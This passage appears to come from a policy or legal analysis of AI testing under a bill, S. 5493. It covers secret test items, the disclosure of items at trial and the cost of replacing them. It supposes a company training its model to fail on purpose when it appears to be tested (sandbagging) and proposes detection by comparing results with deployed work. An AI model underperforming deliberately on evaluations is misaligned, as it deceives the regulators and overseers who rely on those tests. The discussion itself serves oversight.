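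Keeping test items secret does more to prevent cheating to pass than cheating to fail. A system has to see an item, or something very like it, to memorize the answer, but it can deliberately fail an item it has never seen. A company could train its model to draft every contract badly, or to perform badly whenever it appeared to be taking a test. The regulator would have to compare the test results with the work customers received, and retrain a copy of the model to check for hidden abilities. The provision on easy modification in the sponsors' summary of S. 5493 would help, because it covers a system that a developer could easily bring up to the forbidden level.

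The items also couldn't stay secret through a trial. A defendant has a right to challenge the evidence, so the prosecution would have to show at least the defence's experts which items the system had passed. A judge could order the experts not to share them, but the regulator should still retire those items afterwards and have another set ready. If an expert needed four hours per item, as with the median GDPval task, producing the human answers for a new set of 400 would take 1,600 hours. That is less than a year's work for one person, and a small expense for a government prosecuting an AI company.
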